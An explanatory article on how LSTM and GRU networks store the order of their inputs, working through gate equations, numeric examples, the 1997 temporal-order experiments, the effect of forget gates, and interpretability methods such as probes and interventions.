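# How LSTMs store the order of their inputs, and whether explanations can reveal it

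## What an LSTM computes, and what it means to store order

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. The items can be words, sounds or sensor readings, but the experiments most relevant here use arbitrary symbols such as A and B. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the design because existing recurrent neural networks, which apply the same computation at every step and feed the result into the next, rarely learned to connect events far apart in a sequence. Google later used LSTMs in its speech recognition and translation services, and engineers still use them to model physical systems from measurements.

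Order often decides what a sequence means. An alarm that sounds before a valve opens means something different from one that sounds after, even though the log contains the same two entries in both cases. Suppose a sequence contains one A and one B, scattered among distractors, symbols that carry no information about the answer. After the network reads the last symbol, its output can depend on the sequence only through its memory. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes the final state of such a network as a bottleneck between input and output. The central question is whether that final memory differs between "A then B" and "B then A", and if it does, which methods of explaining a network would reveal the difference.

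### The equations

An LSTM layer consists of memory cells. Each cell stores one number, c, and three gates control it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies some other number, so that a gate at 0 blocks it and a gate at 1 lets all of it through. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, give the full computation for step t, which in the notation used here is:

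i(t) = σ(W_i·x(t) + U_i·h(t−1) + b_i)  (input gate)

f(t) = σ(W_f·x(t) + U_f·h(t−1) + b_f)  (forget gate)

o(t) = σ(W_o·x(t) + U_o·h(t−1) + b_o)  (output gate)

g(t) = tanh(W_g·x(t) + U_g·h(t−1) + b_g)  (candidate value)

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)  (memory cell)

h(t) = o(t)·tanh(c(t))  (hidden state)

Here x(t) is the current input, coded as a list of numbers, and h(t−1) is the hidden state of the whole layer one step earlier. Training sets the weights W and U and the offsets b, which then stay the same at every step. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

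The line for c updates the memory. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value is kept (despite the name, a value of 1 keeps everything), g is the candidate value from the current step, and i sets how much of g is added. The amount added, w = i·g, is called the write. The hidden state h is the part of the memory that the rest of the network and the next step's gates can use. When the output gate is near 0, a cell can hold a large value that has no effect outside the cell at that step.

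Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates to resolve a conflict in training. Without them, the same incoming weight has to let the relevant input into the cell and also keep later, irrelevant inputs from disturbing what the cell holds, so training pushes the weight in opposite directions. An input gate removes the conflict because it can be open at one step and shut at the next. The output gate does the same for the weights that lead out of the cell.

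The equations above include a forget gate, which the original 1997 cell lacked. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, incorrectly credit the gate to the 1997 paper. The original update was c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t), which is the modern update with f fixed at 1. According to Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, the forget gate was added first, so that a cell could reset itself, followed by "peephole" connections, which let the gates depend directly on c as well as on h. The equations above omit peepholes. After 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, Greff and colleagues found no variant that clearly beat the standard design, and they found the forget gate to be one of its two most critical parts. Whether a network has a forget gate matters a great deal here, because forgetting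 is one of the ways order enters a cell.

### One cell through three steps

As an example, suppose a layer has a single cell and a single input number x, which is 1 when a particular symbol appears and 0 for a distractor. The layer computes g = tanh(x) and i = σ(2x − 4h(t−1)), and its other two gates are held constant at f = σ(3) = 0.953 and o = σ(2) = 0.881. The cell starts at c = 0 and h = 0, and the sequence is symbol, distractor, symbol.

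| Step | x | Input gate i | Candidate g | Write w = i·g | Kept: f·c(t−1) | New c | New h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.671 | 0 | 0.671 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.113 | 0 | 0 | 0.639 | 0.639 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.503 | 0.762 | 0.383 | 0.609 | 0.992 | 0.668 |

At step 1, the hidden state is zero, the input gate is wide open, and 0.671 is added to the cell. At step 2, the distractor adds nothing, and the cell loses about 5% of its value. At step 3, the symbol from step 1 returns and produces the same candidate value, 0.762, but only 0.383 is added to the cell. The amount is smaller because the hidden state is no longer zero, and its weight of −4 keeps the input gate half closed.

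### Why it matters what a gate depends on

In a standard LSTM, the three gates and the candidate value depend on the current input x(t) and the previous hidden state h(t−1). The previous cell value c(t−1) is used directly only to update c, and it affects the gates only through h. Because the gates and candidate value depend on h(t−1), the same symbol can cause different writes depending on what the network already holds, as in the last row of the table.

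Some recent designs give this up for speed. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removes h(t−1) from the gates and the candidate value so that all steps of a sequence can be computed in parallel. A given symbol then always produces the same gates and the same write, whatever came before it.

In *Where Should a Gate Look?*, Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026) compare gates that depend on the memory's own previous value with gates that depend only on the input, for memories that consist of one number. They use the induction-head task, in which a trigger symbol is followed by some other symbol, and the network must output that other symbol when the trigger returns at the end of the sequence. They prove that a one-number memory whose gate depends on its own previous value can solve the task for any number of symbols and any length. In their construction, the trigger drives the memory to a large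 positive value, which opens the gate for the next symbol. That symbol then moves the memory to a value at which the gate almost closes. If the memory fades at every step, a one-number memory with gates that depend only on the input already fails with three symbols and sequences of five steps.

The positive half of this proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. In trained models with larger memories, Zattra and colleagues still found that state-dependent gates did much better on the induction-head task. Gates that depended on the input did better at selective copying, where you can tell from the symbol itself whether it is worth storing. The A-and-B question is less demanding than the induction-head task, and a cell that forgets can end with different values for the two orders even when its gates depend only on the current symbol.

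### The GRU

Several of the studies to come use a simpler relative of the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has no separate cell. Its whole memory is the hidden state, and Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the update as

h(t) = (1 − z(t))·h(t−1) + z(t)·h̃(t),

where h̃(t) is the candidate value and the update gate z(t) is the share of the memory that the candidate replaces. Both depend on x(t) and h(t−1), and a further "reset" gate controls how strongly h(t−1) affects the candidate. Readers who go to the original papers should watch the letter z. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, use it for the share kept, so a gate near 1 means "copy the old memory" in their equations and "overwrite it" in those of Chung and colleagues.

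An LSTM cell can keep nearly all of its old value and add a new one when f and i are both near 1. A GRU cannot, because its weights on the old and new values always sum to one, so increasing one reduces the other by the same amount. A GRU also has no output gate, so the next step's gates always have access to the full memory. Neither design is clearly better overall. Chung and colleagues found that the better design depended on the dataset, and De Carli and colleagues describe benchmark results in system identification as similarly mixed.

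### Three things that "order" can mean

If an LSTM cell never forgets (f = 1) and each symbol always causes the same write, the cell's final value is the sum of the writes, which is the same in any order. The cell then stores that A and B occurred but not which came first. To store order, a network must violate at least one of these two conditions. In the 1997 experiments, the input gate depended on what the network already held, so the same symbol could cause different writes.

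An LSTM stores order in a useful sense when one fixed rule, applied to its final memory, separates the "A then B" sequences from the "B then A" sequences, wherever the two symbols appear and whatever lies between them. A difference between final memories is not enough, since two different sequences nearly always produce slightly different memories, if only because their distractors differ.

Even so, a network that passes this test may have stored which symbol came first, whether an A occurred somewhere before a B with anything in between, or the exact step at which each symbol occurred. These facts compare as follows, where d stands for a distractor.

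| Sequence | Which came first? | Was there an A somewhere before a B? | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A d B | A | yes | A at 1, B at 3 |
| d A B | A | yes | A at 2, B at 3 |
| B d A | B | no | B at 1, A at 3 |
| B A B | B | yes | B at 1 and 3, A at 2 |

When each symbol occurs once, the first two questions always have matching answers. Their answers differ for BAB, because B comes first but a B also comes after the A.

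In formal language theory, a string contains AB as a *subsequence* if an A occurs somewhere before a B, and as a *substring* if the A comes immediately before the B. *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark that tests how well machine learning systems learn formal languages, includes families of tasks built on subsequences. A language is piecewise testable if a finite number of subsequence checks, joined by "and", "or" and "not", can determine whether a string belongs to it; *Piecewise Testable Languages and Nondeterministic Automata* (2016) gives the standard definition. "A somewhere before B" is one of the simplest examples, but "A came first" is not piecewise testable. The strings ABABAB and BABABA start with different letters, yet both contain every three-letter string of A's and B's as a subsequence, so checks of up to three letters cannot tell them apart. The same problem arises for longer checks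 with longer alternating strings. When symbols can repeat, knowing which subsequences of some limited length occurred does not always reveal which symbol came first.

Storing exact steps takes much more information. In a sequence of 100 steps with one A and one B, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible placements, which take more than 13 bits to record, while the order of A and B takes one bit. A network that has stored every exact step has also stored the answers to the other two questions, but it can store those answers without storing the exact steps.

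A network can also learn a shortcut. If every training sequence contains exactly one A and one B, the network can work out which came first by remembering only the most recent of the two. If that was B, A must have come first. Such a network answers every training question correctly without storing anything about the earlier symbol. It would fail on ABA, where the last symbol is A and the shortcut wrongly implies that B came first. Accuracy on sequences with one A and one B therefore cannot show whether a network has stored which symbol came first or which came last, so tests need sequences with repeated symbols.

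### How training reaches back in time

An LSTM learns its weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, and training repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation through time finds that direction by unrolling the recurrent network into a deep network with one layer per step, all sharing the same weights, and applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. Many researchers derived this method independently, and according to *Reservoir Computing* (2025), Paul Werbos popularised it in 1990.

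The difficulty comes from the chain rule. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the influence of step k on the cost at step T as a product that includes one factor for each of the T − k steps between them. If no factor is larger than some η below 1, the influence shrinks at least as fast as η^(T−k). With η = 0.9 and a lag of 100 steps, less than 0.003% of it remains. Because of this vanishing gradient, training adjusts the network to recent inputs and hardly at all to distant ones. Factors above 1 can produce the opposite problem, the exploding gradient. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber calculated that in networks built from logistic sigmoid units, the error signal tends to vanish whenever all weights are below 4 in absolute value, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 0.25.

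Their remedy was the cell. In the 1997 design, the error signal is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step back along the path from c(t) to c(t−1), so it can travel back through any number of steps without shrinking. They called this the constant error carousel. With a forget gate, the factor on that path becomes f(t), as the training equations in Greff and colleagues show, and small departures from 1 compound. The gate of 0.953 in the worked example leaves under 1% of the signal after 100 steps, while a gate of 0.999 leaves 90%. Fan and colleagues note that the network must also learn the gate values that keep the path open, through gradients that may already have decayed. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights as memory gets longer, even in a network with stable dynamics. An LSTM may therefore be able to represent order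 but still fail to learn it.

### Attributions, probes and interventions

An attribution method scores each input by how much it contributed to one particular output. For example, it gives separate scores to the A at step 3 and the B at step 40. The scores are often shown as a heatmap over the sequence.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. If a probe given only the final memory can tell which symbol came first in sequences it wasn't trained on, the memory contains that information, though the network may not use it.

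An intervention changes an internal value and checks whether the output changes as predicted, which gives evidence about whether the network uses that value. Csordás and colleagues use interchange interventions, which take the new value from a run of the same network on a different input. For example, one could run an LSTM on A d B and on B d A, then copy part of the final memory from the first run into the second. Copying the whole memory would show little, because the output depends on nothing else. But if copying a single cell switches the answer from "B first" to "A first" across many pairs of sequences, that cell stores the order in a form that the output depends on.

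## 1997: recording order with the input gate alone

In the last experiment of their 1997 paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested whether an LSTM can store order. The network read a long sequence, almost all of it distractors, and then had to report a few relevant symbols in the order they had appeared. Because the original cell had no forget gate, the network could store order only through what it wrote to the cell.

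### The temporal order experiments

The experiment has two versions. In Task 6a, each sequence begins with the symbol E and ends with the symbol B, which marks when the network must answer. Two of the symbols in between are relevant, each either X or Y, and the rest are distractors chosen at random from a, b, c and d. The network must sort the sequence into one of four classes: XX, XY, YX or YY. Task 6b adds a third relevant symbol, which makes eight classes. In both tasks, the network receives an error signal only at the end of the sequence.

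| | Task 6a | Task 6b |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | 100 to 110 | 100 to 110 |
| Positions of the relevant symbols | 10–20 and 50–60 | 10–20, 33–43 and 66–76 |
| Memory cells | 4 | 6 |
| Weights | 156 | 308 |
| Learning rate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Training runs | 20 | 10 |
| Mean number of training sequences needed | 31,390 | 571,100 |
| Mean errors on 2,560 test sequences | 1 | 2 |

The cells were grouped in pairs called blocks, and each pair shared an input gate and an output gate. Every cell and gate received the current symbol and the outputs of the cells and gates. The input gates started nearly shut, with offsets of −2, −4 and (in Task 6b) −6, which correspond to gates about 12%, 2% and 0.2% open. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose negative offsets because repeated small writes of the same sign push a cell away from zero early in training, but the exact values hardly mattered.

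Training ended once the average error was below 0.1 and the network had classified the latest 2,000 sequences correctly. In testing, an answer counted as correct only if every output unit came within 0.3 of its target. No network made more than three errors.

A network could not have reached these scores by remembering only the last relevant symbol, although that would be enough if every sequence contained exactly one X and one Y. In Task 6a, such a network could not tell XY from YY, or YX from XX, so it would be right half the time if the four classes are equally common. Counting the Xs and Ys would raise this to 75%, because only XY and YX have the same counts. In Task 6b, where eight classes share four possible counts, counting would give only 50%.

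The choice of classes also made the task easier to learn. In Task 6a, a network that stores only one of the two symbols narrows four classes to two. This lowers its error, and it can learn to store the other symbol later. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber contrast this with a delayed XOR problem, in which the network must report whether two widely separated inputs differ. Storing only one input doesn't reduce the error in that problem, because the other is equally likely to match it or differ. They expected their training method, which cut off error signals once they left a cell, to have trouble with such problems. Task 6a would have been one of them if XX and YY had formed one class and XY and YX the other.

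### Why addition loses order

When a cell never forgets and its writes depend only on the current symbol, its final value is the sum of those writes:

c(T) = w(1) + w(2) + … + w(T).

Let w_A and w_B be the writes that A and B cause. Swapping the two symbols turns w_A + w_B into w_B + w_A and does not change the distractors' total, so the final cell values are identical.

A larger network does not help, because the argument applies to every cell in the layer. A more powerful output layer does not help either, because it receives identical values for the two orders. The output gate could make a difference only through the last symbol, which is always the same in the temporal order task.

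Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and Globerson (2020), in *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models*, start from a general form of this fact. Functions that ignore the order of their inputs can be written as

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)),

a result they credit to earlier work on a design called DeepSets. In the LSTM above, φ gives the writes that a symbol causes in all the cells, and ρ stands for everything the network does with the final sums. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues wanted recurrent networks to ignore order, for tasks such as finding the range of a set of numbers. They proved that a network does so if, from every memory state it can reach, any two inputs lead to the same new state whichever of them comes first. A network that stores order must therefore have at least one reachable state from which swapping two neighbouring inputs changes the result. A cell that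 only adds fixed writes has no such state.

The impossibility proof by Zattra and colleagues does not cover the 1997 cell, because it assumes a memory that fades.

### An input gate that depends on the memory

The 1997 design escapes the problem because its input gates also receive the outputs of memory cells. Two cells are enough to show how. Both keep their values indefinitely (f = 1), and both output gates stay fully open, so h = tanh(c). Cell 1 adds 1 whenever an A arrives and ignores everything else. Cell 2 has a candidate value of 1 when a B arrives and 0 otherwise, and its input gate depends on cell 1:

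i₂(t) = σ(20·h₁(t−1) − 7.6).

(A tanh never quite reaches 1, but tanh(4) is 0.9993, so the example rounds very little.)

Before any A has arrived, h₁ is 0 and the gate is nearly shut, at σ(−7.6) = 0.0005. After one A, h₁ is tanh(1) = 0.762 and the gate is σ(7.6) = 0.9995. The offset of −7.6 puts the switching point halfway between these two values of h₁.

| Sequence | h₁ just before the B | Cell 2's input gate at the B | Final c₁ | Final c₂ |
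|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.762 | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| A, 100 distractors, B | 0.762 | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| B, A | 0 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| B, 100 distractors, A | 0 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |

Cell 1 ends at 1 in all four rows, so its final value contains no information about order. Cell 2 ends near 1 if the A came before the B and near 0 if it came after. The number of distractors makes no difference, because their candidate values are zero and neither cell decays. In a trained network, the distractors' writes are only close to zero, so they can add up over a long enough lag.

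With repeated symbols, cell 2 holds the number of B's that arrived after the first A. Its value therefore shows whether an A came somewhere before a B, but not which symbol came first. After BAB, for example, it holds about 1, although B came first. Each B that arrives while the gate is shut still adds 0.0005, so about a thousand early B's would bring the cell to 0.5, half the value produced by one B after an A.

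A network's writes can depend on its memory without the network storing order. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues construct a recurrent network with three hidden units that computes parity, which is whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each 1 flips the memory between 0 and 1, so its effect depends on what the memory already holds, but the final value is the same for every ordering of the sequence.

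In their 2026 comparison, Zattra and colleagues got the strongest overall results from gates that depend on both the current symbol and the memory, as the 1997 input gate does.

### A circuit for "which came first"

To store which symbol came first, a network has to let in the first relevant symbol and block all later ones. This again takes two cells, but the gate works in the opposite direction.

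Cell 1 adds 1 for every A and every B. It is at 0 until a relevant symbol arrives, and at 1 or more from then on. Cell 2 has a candidate value of +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for a distractor, and its input gate is

i₂(t) = σ(7.6 − 20·h₁(t−1)).

The gate is open while cell 1 is empty and closes once cell 1 has a value. Both cells update at the same step, but the gate depends on h₁ from the previous step, so the first relevant symbol enters cell 2 before the gate closes. For the sequence BAB, on which the previous circuit failed, the values are as follows.

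| Step | Symbol | h₁ before the step | Cell 2's input gate | Cell 2's candidate | New c₁ | New c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 0.9995 | −1 | 1 | −0.9995 |
| 2 | A | 0.762 | 0.0005 | +1 | 2 | −0.9990 |
| 3 | B | 0.964 | 0.00001 | −1 | 3 | −0.9990 |

The rule "positive means A came first, negative means B came first" now works for repeated symbols too. ABABAB leaves cell 2 at about 0.999 and BABABA leaves it at about −0.999, although both strings contain three A's and three B's. The leak is also much smaller than before, because h₁ keeps rising towards 1 as more relevant symbols arrive, closing the gate further. After a first A, it would take roughly 240,000 B's to bring cell 2 back to zero.

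Cell 2 could not control its own gate in this circuit because an A leaves it with a positive hidden state and a B leaves it with a negative one. A gate applies σ to a weighted sum, so if the positive value shuts the gate, the negative value opens it further. A single cell can both store the symbol and shut its own gate if A and B leave positive values of different sizes. For example, if A writes 1 and B writes 0.5, either value is large enough to shut an input gate of σ(9 − 40h), where h is the cell's own hidden state.

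The two-cell circuit can be extended to Task 6a with a third cell that adds 1 for every X and subtracts 1 for every Y, unconditionally. Cell 3 ends at 2 for XX, −2 for YY, and 0 for both XY and YX. The sign of cell 2 distinguishes XY from YX. Only cell 2 stores order, while cells 1 and 3 hold counts. Researchers later set gates by hand in much the same way to build networks known to store order.

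### What the trained networks did

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe several ways in which an LSTM can solve Task 6a. One adds a stage to the first-arrival circuit, so that block 1 stores the first relevant symbol and block 2 the second. Block 1's gate depends on the block's own output, so it can be open while the block is empty and shut once it is full. Block 2's gate depends on block 1 and opens only after block 1 has stored its symbol.

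According to the paper, typical solutions used only one block. The block stored the first relevant symbol, and when the second arrived, the block's value changed by an amount that depended on the first. One of the two mechanisms Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report for this is a conditional input gate, which takes one value if an X arrives when the block is empty and another if the block is full.

The other mechanism works through the candidate value. A strong positive connection leads from the cell's output back to its own input, so the stored symbol influences what the next write will be. As a worked example, suppose that the input gate opens fully for X and Y and stays shut for distractors, and that

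g(t) = tanh(x(t) + 2·h(t−1)),

where x is 1 for X and −1 for Y. If X comes first, it writes tanh(1) = 0.76, which gives a hidden state of 0.64. A Y that follows would push the cell down if it acted alone, but the feedback of 2 × 0.64 outweighs it. The candidate value is tanh(0.28) = 0.28, and the cell rises to 1.04. The four classes end at these values:

| Class | First write | Second write | Final c |
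|---|---|---|---|
| XX | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.74 |
| XY | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| YX | −0.76 | −0.28 | −1.04 |
| YY | −0.76 | −0.98 | −1.74 |

A single cell separates all four classes here, although its input gate depends only on the current symbol. Without the feedback term, the cell would end at 0 for both XY and YX. Inspecting only the gates of such a network would therefore not reveal how it stores the order.

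The evidence for these mechanisms is limited by present standards. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe them in a few sentences and do not show recordings of the gates, say how many of the 20 trained networks used each mechanism, or report any intervention on the stored values.

A network could also reach high accuracy on Task 6a by using elapsed time to tell early symbols from late ones. In testing as in training, the first relevant symbol always arrives between steps 10 and 20, and the second between steps 50 and 60. A cell that adds 0.02 at every step holds at most 0.4 during the early window and at least 1 during the late one, and another cell's input gate can depend on that difference. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber doubted that gradient-trained networks could learn to tell 99 steps from 100, but saw no difficulty in telling 3 from 11, so a network could learn timing this coarse. Such a network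 would pass every test in the paper but would fail if both symbols arrived between steps 50 and 60. The account of full and empty blocks suggests that the 1997 networks did not work this way, but the paper includes no test with the symbols in other positions.

### A small reproduction from 2026

In May 2026, Claude Code, an AI coding agent from Anthropic, reimplemented both tasks for cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026), a collection of 58 small programs that repeat experiments from Schmidhuber's papers. The collection's version of Task 6a, *temporal-order-3bit*, uses four cells without a forget gate. The network was trained five times from different random starts, and by the end of each run it classified all 512 validation sequences correctly. The accuracy of a plain recurrent network with four units stayed between 23% and 29%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

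The setup is easier than the original. Sequences have 50 symbols instead of 100 to 110, and the two relevant symbols can be as little as 13 steps apart, compared with at least 30 in 1997. Each cell has its own gates, and training uses Adam, a newer form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The median run needed about 6,400 sequences to reach 95% accuracy. This is not comparable with the original's 31,390, which came from longer sequences and a much stricter stopping rule. The agent's notes also contain mistakes about the 1997 paper. For instance, they list its loss function as cross-entropy instead of squared error, and its test set size as unspecified, although the paper gives it as 2,560.

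For Task 6b, cybertronai's *temporal-order-4bit* uses six cells. All five runs reached 100% accuracy at some point in training, but one later got worse and ended with five errors in 512. In four of the five, the network's answer had the right number of X's and Y's in the wrong order, such as YXX for XYX. Five errors are too few to establish a pattern, but a network that stored the counts more reliably than the order would be expected to make this kind of mistake.

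The agent also recorded the trained Task 6a network on one sequence from each class. The input gates opened at the two relevant symbols and stayed near zero at the distractors, and the cell values jumped at the same two steps. According to cybertronai, one cell held the first symbol and another held the second, each using a positive value for X and a negative value for Y. This matches the two-block solution from 1997.

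The hidden state must have differed from zero before the last few steps, so cybertronai's statement that it carries information only then, when the output gates open, cannot be literally true. The gates and candidate values in this network depend only on the current symbol and the hidden state. If the hidden state had been zero until after the second relevant symbol, every write would have depended on the symbol alone, and the sums for XY and YX would have been identical. The earlier hidden values were perhaps too small to stand out in a plot. With a weight of 20 on an input gate, a hidden value of 0.2 is enough to take the gate from 2% open to 50%.

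## 2000 onwards: how the forget gate makes order visible in a single cell

In the 1997 experiments, every sequence had a clear beginning, and the network's memory went back to zero before the next one started. Many real inputs, such as a sensor feed, have no such boundaries. A cell that never forgets keeps adding writes as long as the input lasts, so its value c can grow without limit. The rest of the network receives tanh(c), which barely changes once c is large. Raising c from 5 to 5.5 raises tanh(c) by less than 0.0001, so the cell can pass on almost nothing new.

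In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) added the forget gate so that a cell could learn when to clear itself. They tested it on continual versions of standard benchmark problems, in which one sequence follows another without a marked end. The original LSTM and the other recurrent networks they compared failed, but LSTMs with forget gates solved the problems easily. The gate also makes order visible in a single cell, which can end at different values for AB and BA even when every gate depends only on the current symbol.

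### The order difference

Suppose that A always causes the write w_A and sets the forget gate to f_A, while B causes w_B and sets the gate to f_B. Starting from zero, an A takes the cell to w_A. When a B follows, the cell keeps the share f_B of that value and adds w_B. The final values are

AB: c = f_B·w_A + w_B

BA: c = f_A·w_B + w_A

and subtracting the value for BA from the value for AB gives the order difference

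D = w_B(1 − f_A) − w_A(1 − f_B).

When both forget gates are 1, D is zero, as in the 1997 cell. The cell's starting value doesn't affect D, because starting at c₀ instead of zero adds f_A·f_B·c₀ to the final value in either order.

A forget gate below 1 gives each symbol a resting value, r = w/(1 − f). If the symbol keeps arriving, the cell approaches r, because at that value each step removes exactly as much as it adds. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, build their analysis of a wider class of recurrent models on the same fixed point. Each update becomes a weighted average of the old value and the resting value,

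c(t) = f·c(t−1) + (1 − f)·r,

and the order difference becomes

D = (1 − f_A)(1 − f_B)(r_B − r_A).

Each symbol moves the cell's value part of the way towards that symbol's own resting value. If the forget gate is below 1 for both of two symbols, swapping their order changes the cell's final value exactly when their resting values differ.

If w_A = 0.8, w_B = −0.8 and f_A = f_B = 0.5, the resting values are 1.6 and −1.6. After AB the cell holds 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.4, and after BA it holds +0.4. Without forgetting, the cell would hold 0 after either order.

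The table shows this example, every way the difference can vanish, and one case in which only one symbol causes forgetting.

| f_A | w_A | f_B | w_B | AB | BA | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | Resting values differ |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | Neither symbol causes forgetting |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Both resting values are 0.8 |
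| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | A leaves the cell unchanged |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | B clears the cell |

The third row shows that the two orders can give the same result even when the gates and writes differ. The last row is closest to what Gers and colleagues intended, since B acts as a reset. The cell stores order in this case because a reset erases only what came before it.

In a full LSTM, the gates and candidate values also depend on the hidden state, so forgetting combines with the conditional writes of 1997. Let w_B′ and f_B′ be the write and forget gate for a B that arrives after an A, and define w_A′ and f_A′ in the same way for an A that arrives after a B. The order difference is then

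D = (w_B′ − w_B) − (w_A′ − w_A) + w_B(1 − f_A′) − w_A(1 − f_B′).

The two bracketed differences at the start are the changes that the earlier symbol causes in each write. The other two terms come from forgetting. In the two-cell circuit that detected an A before a B, the whole difference of 0.999 came from the change in B's write. In a trained LSTM, the contributions can reinforce each other or cancel, so recording the forget gate alone does not show whether the cell stores order.

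### Distractors turn order into a matter of time

If every distractor writes nothing and sets the forget gate to f_d, each distractor that arrives after the second relevant symbol multiplies the stored value by f_d. After 100 of them, the example's ±0.4 has shrunk to about ±0.146 if f_d is 0.99, and to about ±0.00001 if f_d is 0.9. The sign is still correct in both cases, but even tiny writes could overwhelm the smaller value. If each distractor also wrote just 0.001, the cell with a gate of 0.9 would approach 0.01, about 900 times the size of the value that carries the order.

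Distractors between A and B weaken only the earlier symbol's contribution. With n distractors, the cell holds 0.4·f_d^n − 0.8 just after the B. More distractors between the symbols therefore make the final value larger in magnitude, while more distractors after the B make it smaller. With f_d = 0.99, these effects can offset each other.

| Sequence | Final c |
|---|---|
| A, B | −0.400 |
| A, 100 distractors, B | −0.654 |
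| A, 100 distractors, B, 49 distractors | −0.399 |
| B, A | 0.400 |
| B, 100 distractors, A, 49 distractors | 0.399 |

The size of the value depends on both the length of the gap and the length of the wait. Its sign still gives the order in every row, because A and B push the cell to opposite sides of zero, and distractors move it towards zero without crossing.

A cell whose writes have the same sign is less reliable. Suppose that w_A = 0.8, w_B = 0.4 and both gates are again 0.5. AB ends at 0.8 and BA at 1.0, so the order difference is not zero. But 22 distractors after BA bring the cell down to 0.80, so a final value of 0.8 could mean either that B came last with no distractors after it, or that A came last and 22 distractors followed. No fixed threshold on this cell separates the two orders at every lag, so the cell on its own fails the test for storing order.

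A second cell can resolve the ambiguity. If it has the same gates and writes 0.8 for either symbol, it ends at 1.2 in both orders, so it stores nothing about order by itself. Subtracting 0.75 times its value from the first cell's gives −0.1 for AB and +0.1 for BA. Distractors shrink both cells by the same factor, so the sign stays the same however many distractors follow. A probe that tested one cell at a time could miss an order that a simple combination of two cells reveals.

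In the input-gate circuit of 1997, the stored order did not depend on elapsed time, because the cells never lost anything. A modern LSTM can come close to this if its forget gate is half closed at A and B but nearly 1 at distractors. With f_d = 0.999, the ±0.4 of the first example is still ±0.36 after 100 distractors. Gates this close to 1 also help training. If the forget gate instead has the same value at every step, a cell with fixed writes can reflect order only through how long ago each write happened.

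### Last is easier to store than first

When symbols repeat, the sign of the cell with gates of 0.5 and writes of ±0.8 always shows which symbol came *last*, because the remains of all earlier symbols add up to less than the 0.8 of the latest write. Using this sign to tell which symbol came first is the shortcut that fails on ABA.

Could a different choice of gates make the cell show which symbol came *first*? One way to find out is to compare AB with BA when the same n pairs AB follow each of them. Both sequences then contain the same number of A's and B's and end in the same symbol, so only the first two symbols can separate them. The later symbols multiply the original difference by the gates, which leaves

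D·(f_A·f_B)^n.

With the gates at 0.5, ten further pairs reduce the difference from 0.8 to less than a millionth. Gates closer to 1 preserve the difference for longer but make D smaller to begin with. If both gates equal f and writes lie between −1 and 1, D cannot exceed 2(1 − f), which is zero when f = 1. After 50 further pairs, the largest difference that can remain is about 0.007, when f ≈ 0.99.

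This holds for every cell in a layer whose gates and writes depend only on the current symbol. Because a computer stores numbers with limited precision, the memories become identical after a long enough sequence, and no output layer can then recover which symbol came first. The first-arrival circuit avoids this problem because its input gate closes after the first relevant symbol.

### The GRU and newer models with input-only gates

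In a GRU whose update gate and candidate depend only on the current symbol, the share kept is 1 − z and the write is z·h̃. Each symbol's resting value is therefore its candidate h̃, and the order difference is

D = z_A·z_B·(h̃_B − h̃_A).

A GRU cannot write without forgetting, so any two symbols with different candidates leave a trace of their order once both have entered the memory. (Trained GRUs can also code a symbol's position by the size of a stored vector.)

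A standard GRU or LSTM also has hidden-state feedback, but several newer designs leave it out. Two of these, minGRU and minLSTM from *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, also remove the tanh that limits the candidate's size. According to *Minimal Convolutional RNNs Accelerate Spatiotemporal Learning* (2025), minLSTM rescales the forget and input gates to sum to one and has no output gate. Mamba is a state-space model designed for language modeling. Shakerinava and colleagues give its update in a form that has the same structure.

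| Model | Share kept | Write | Resting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell with input-only gates | f | w | w/(1 − f) |
| GRU with input-only gates | 1 − z | z·h̃ | h̃ |
| minLSTM | f/(f + i) | i·g/(f + i) | g |
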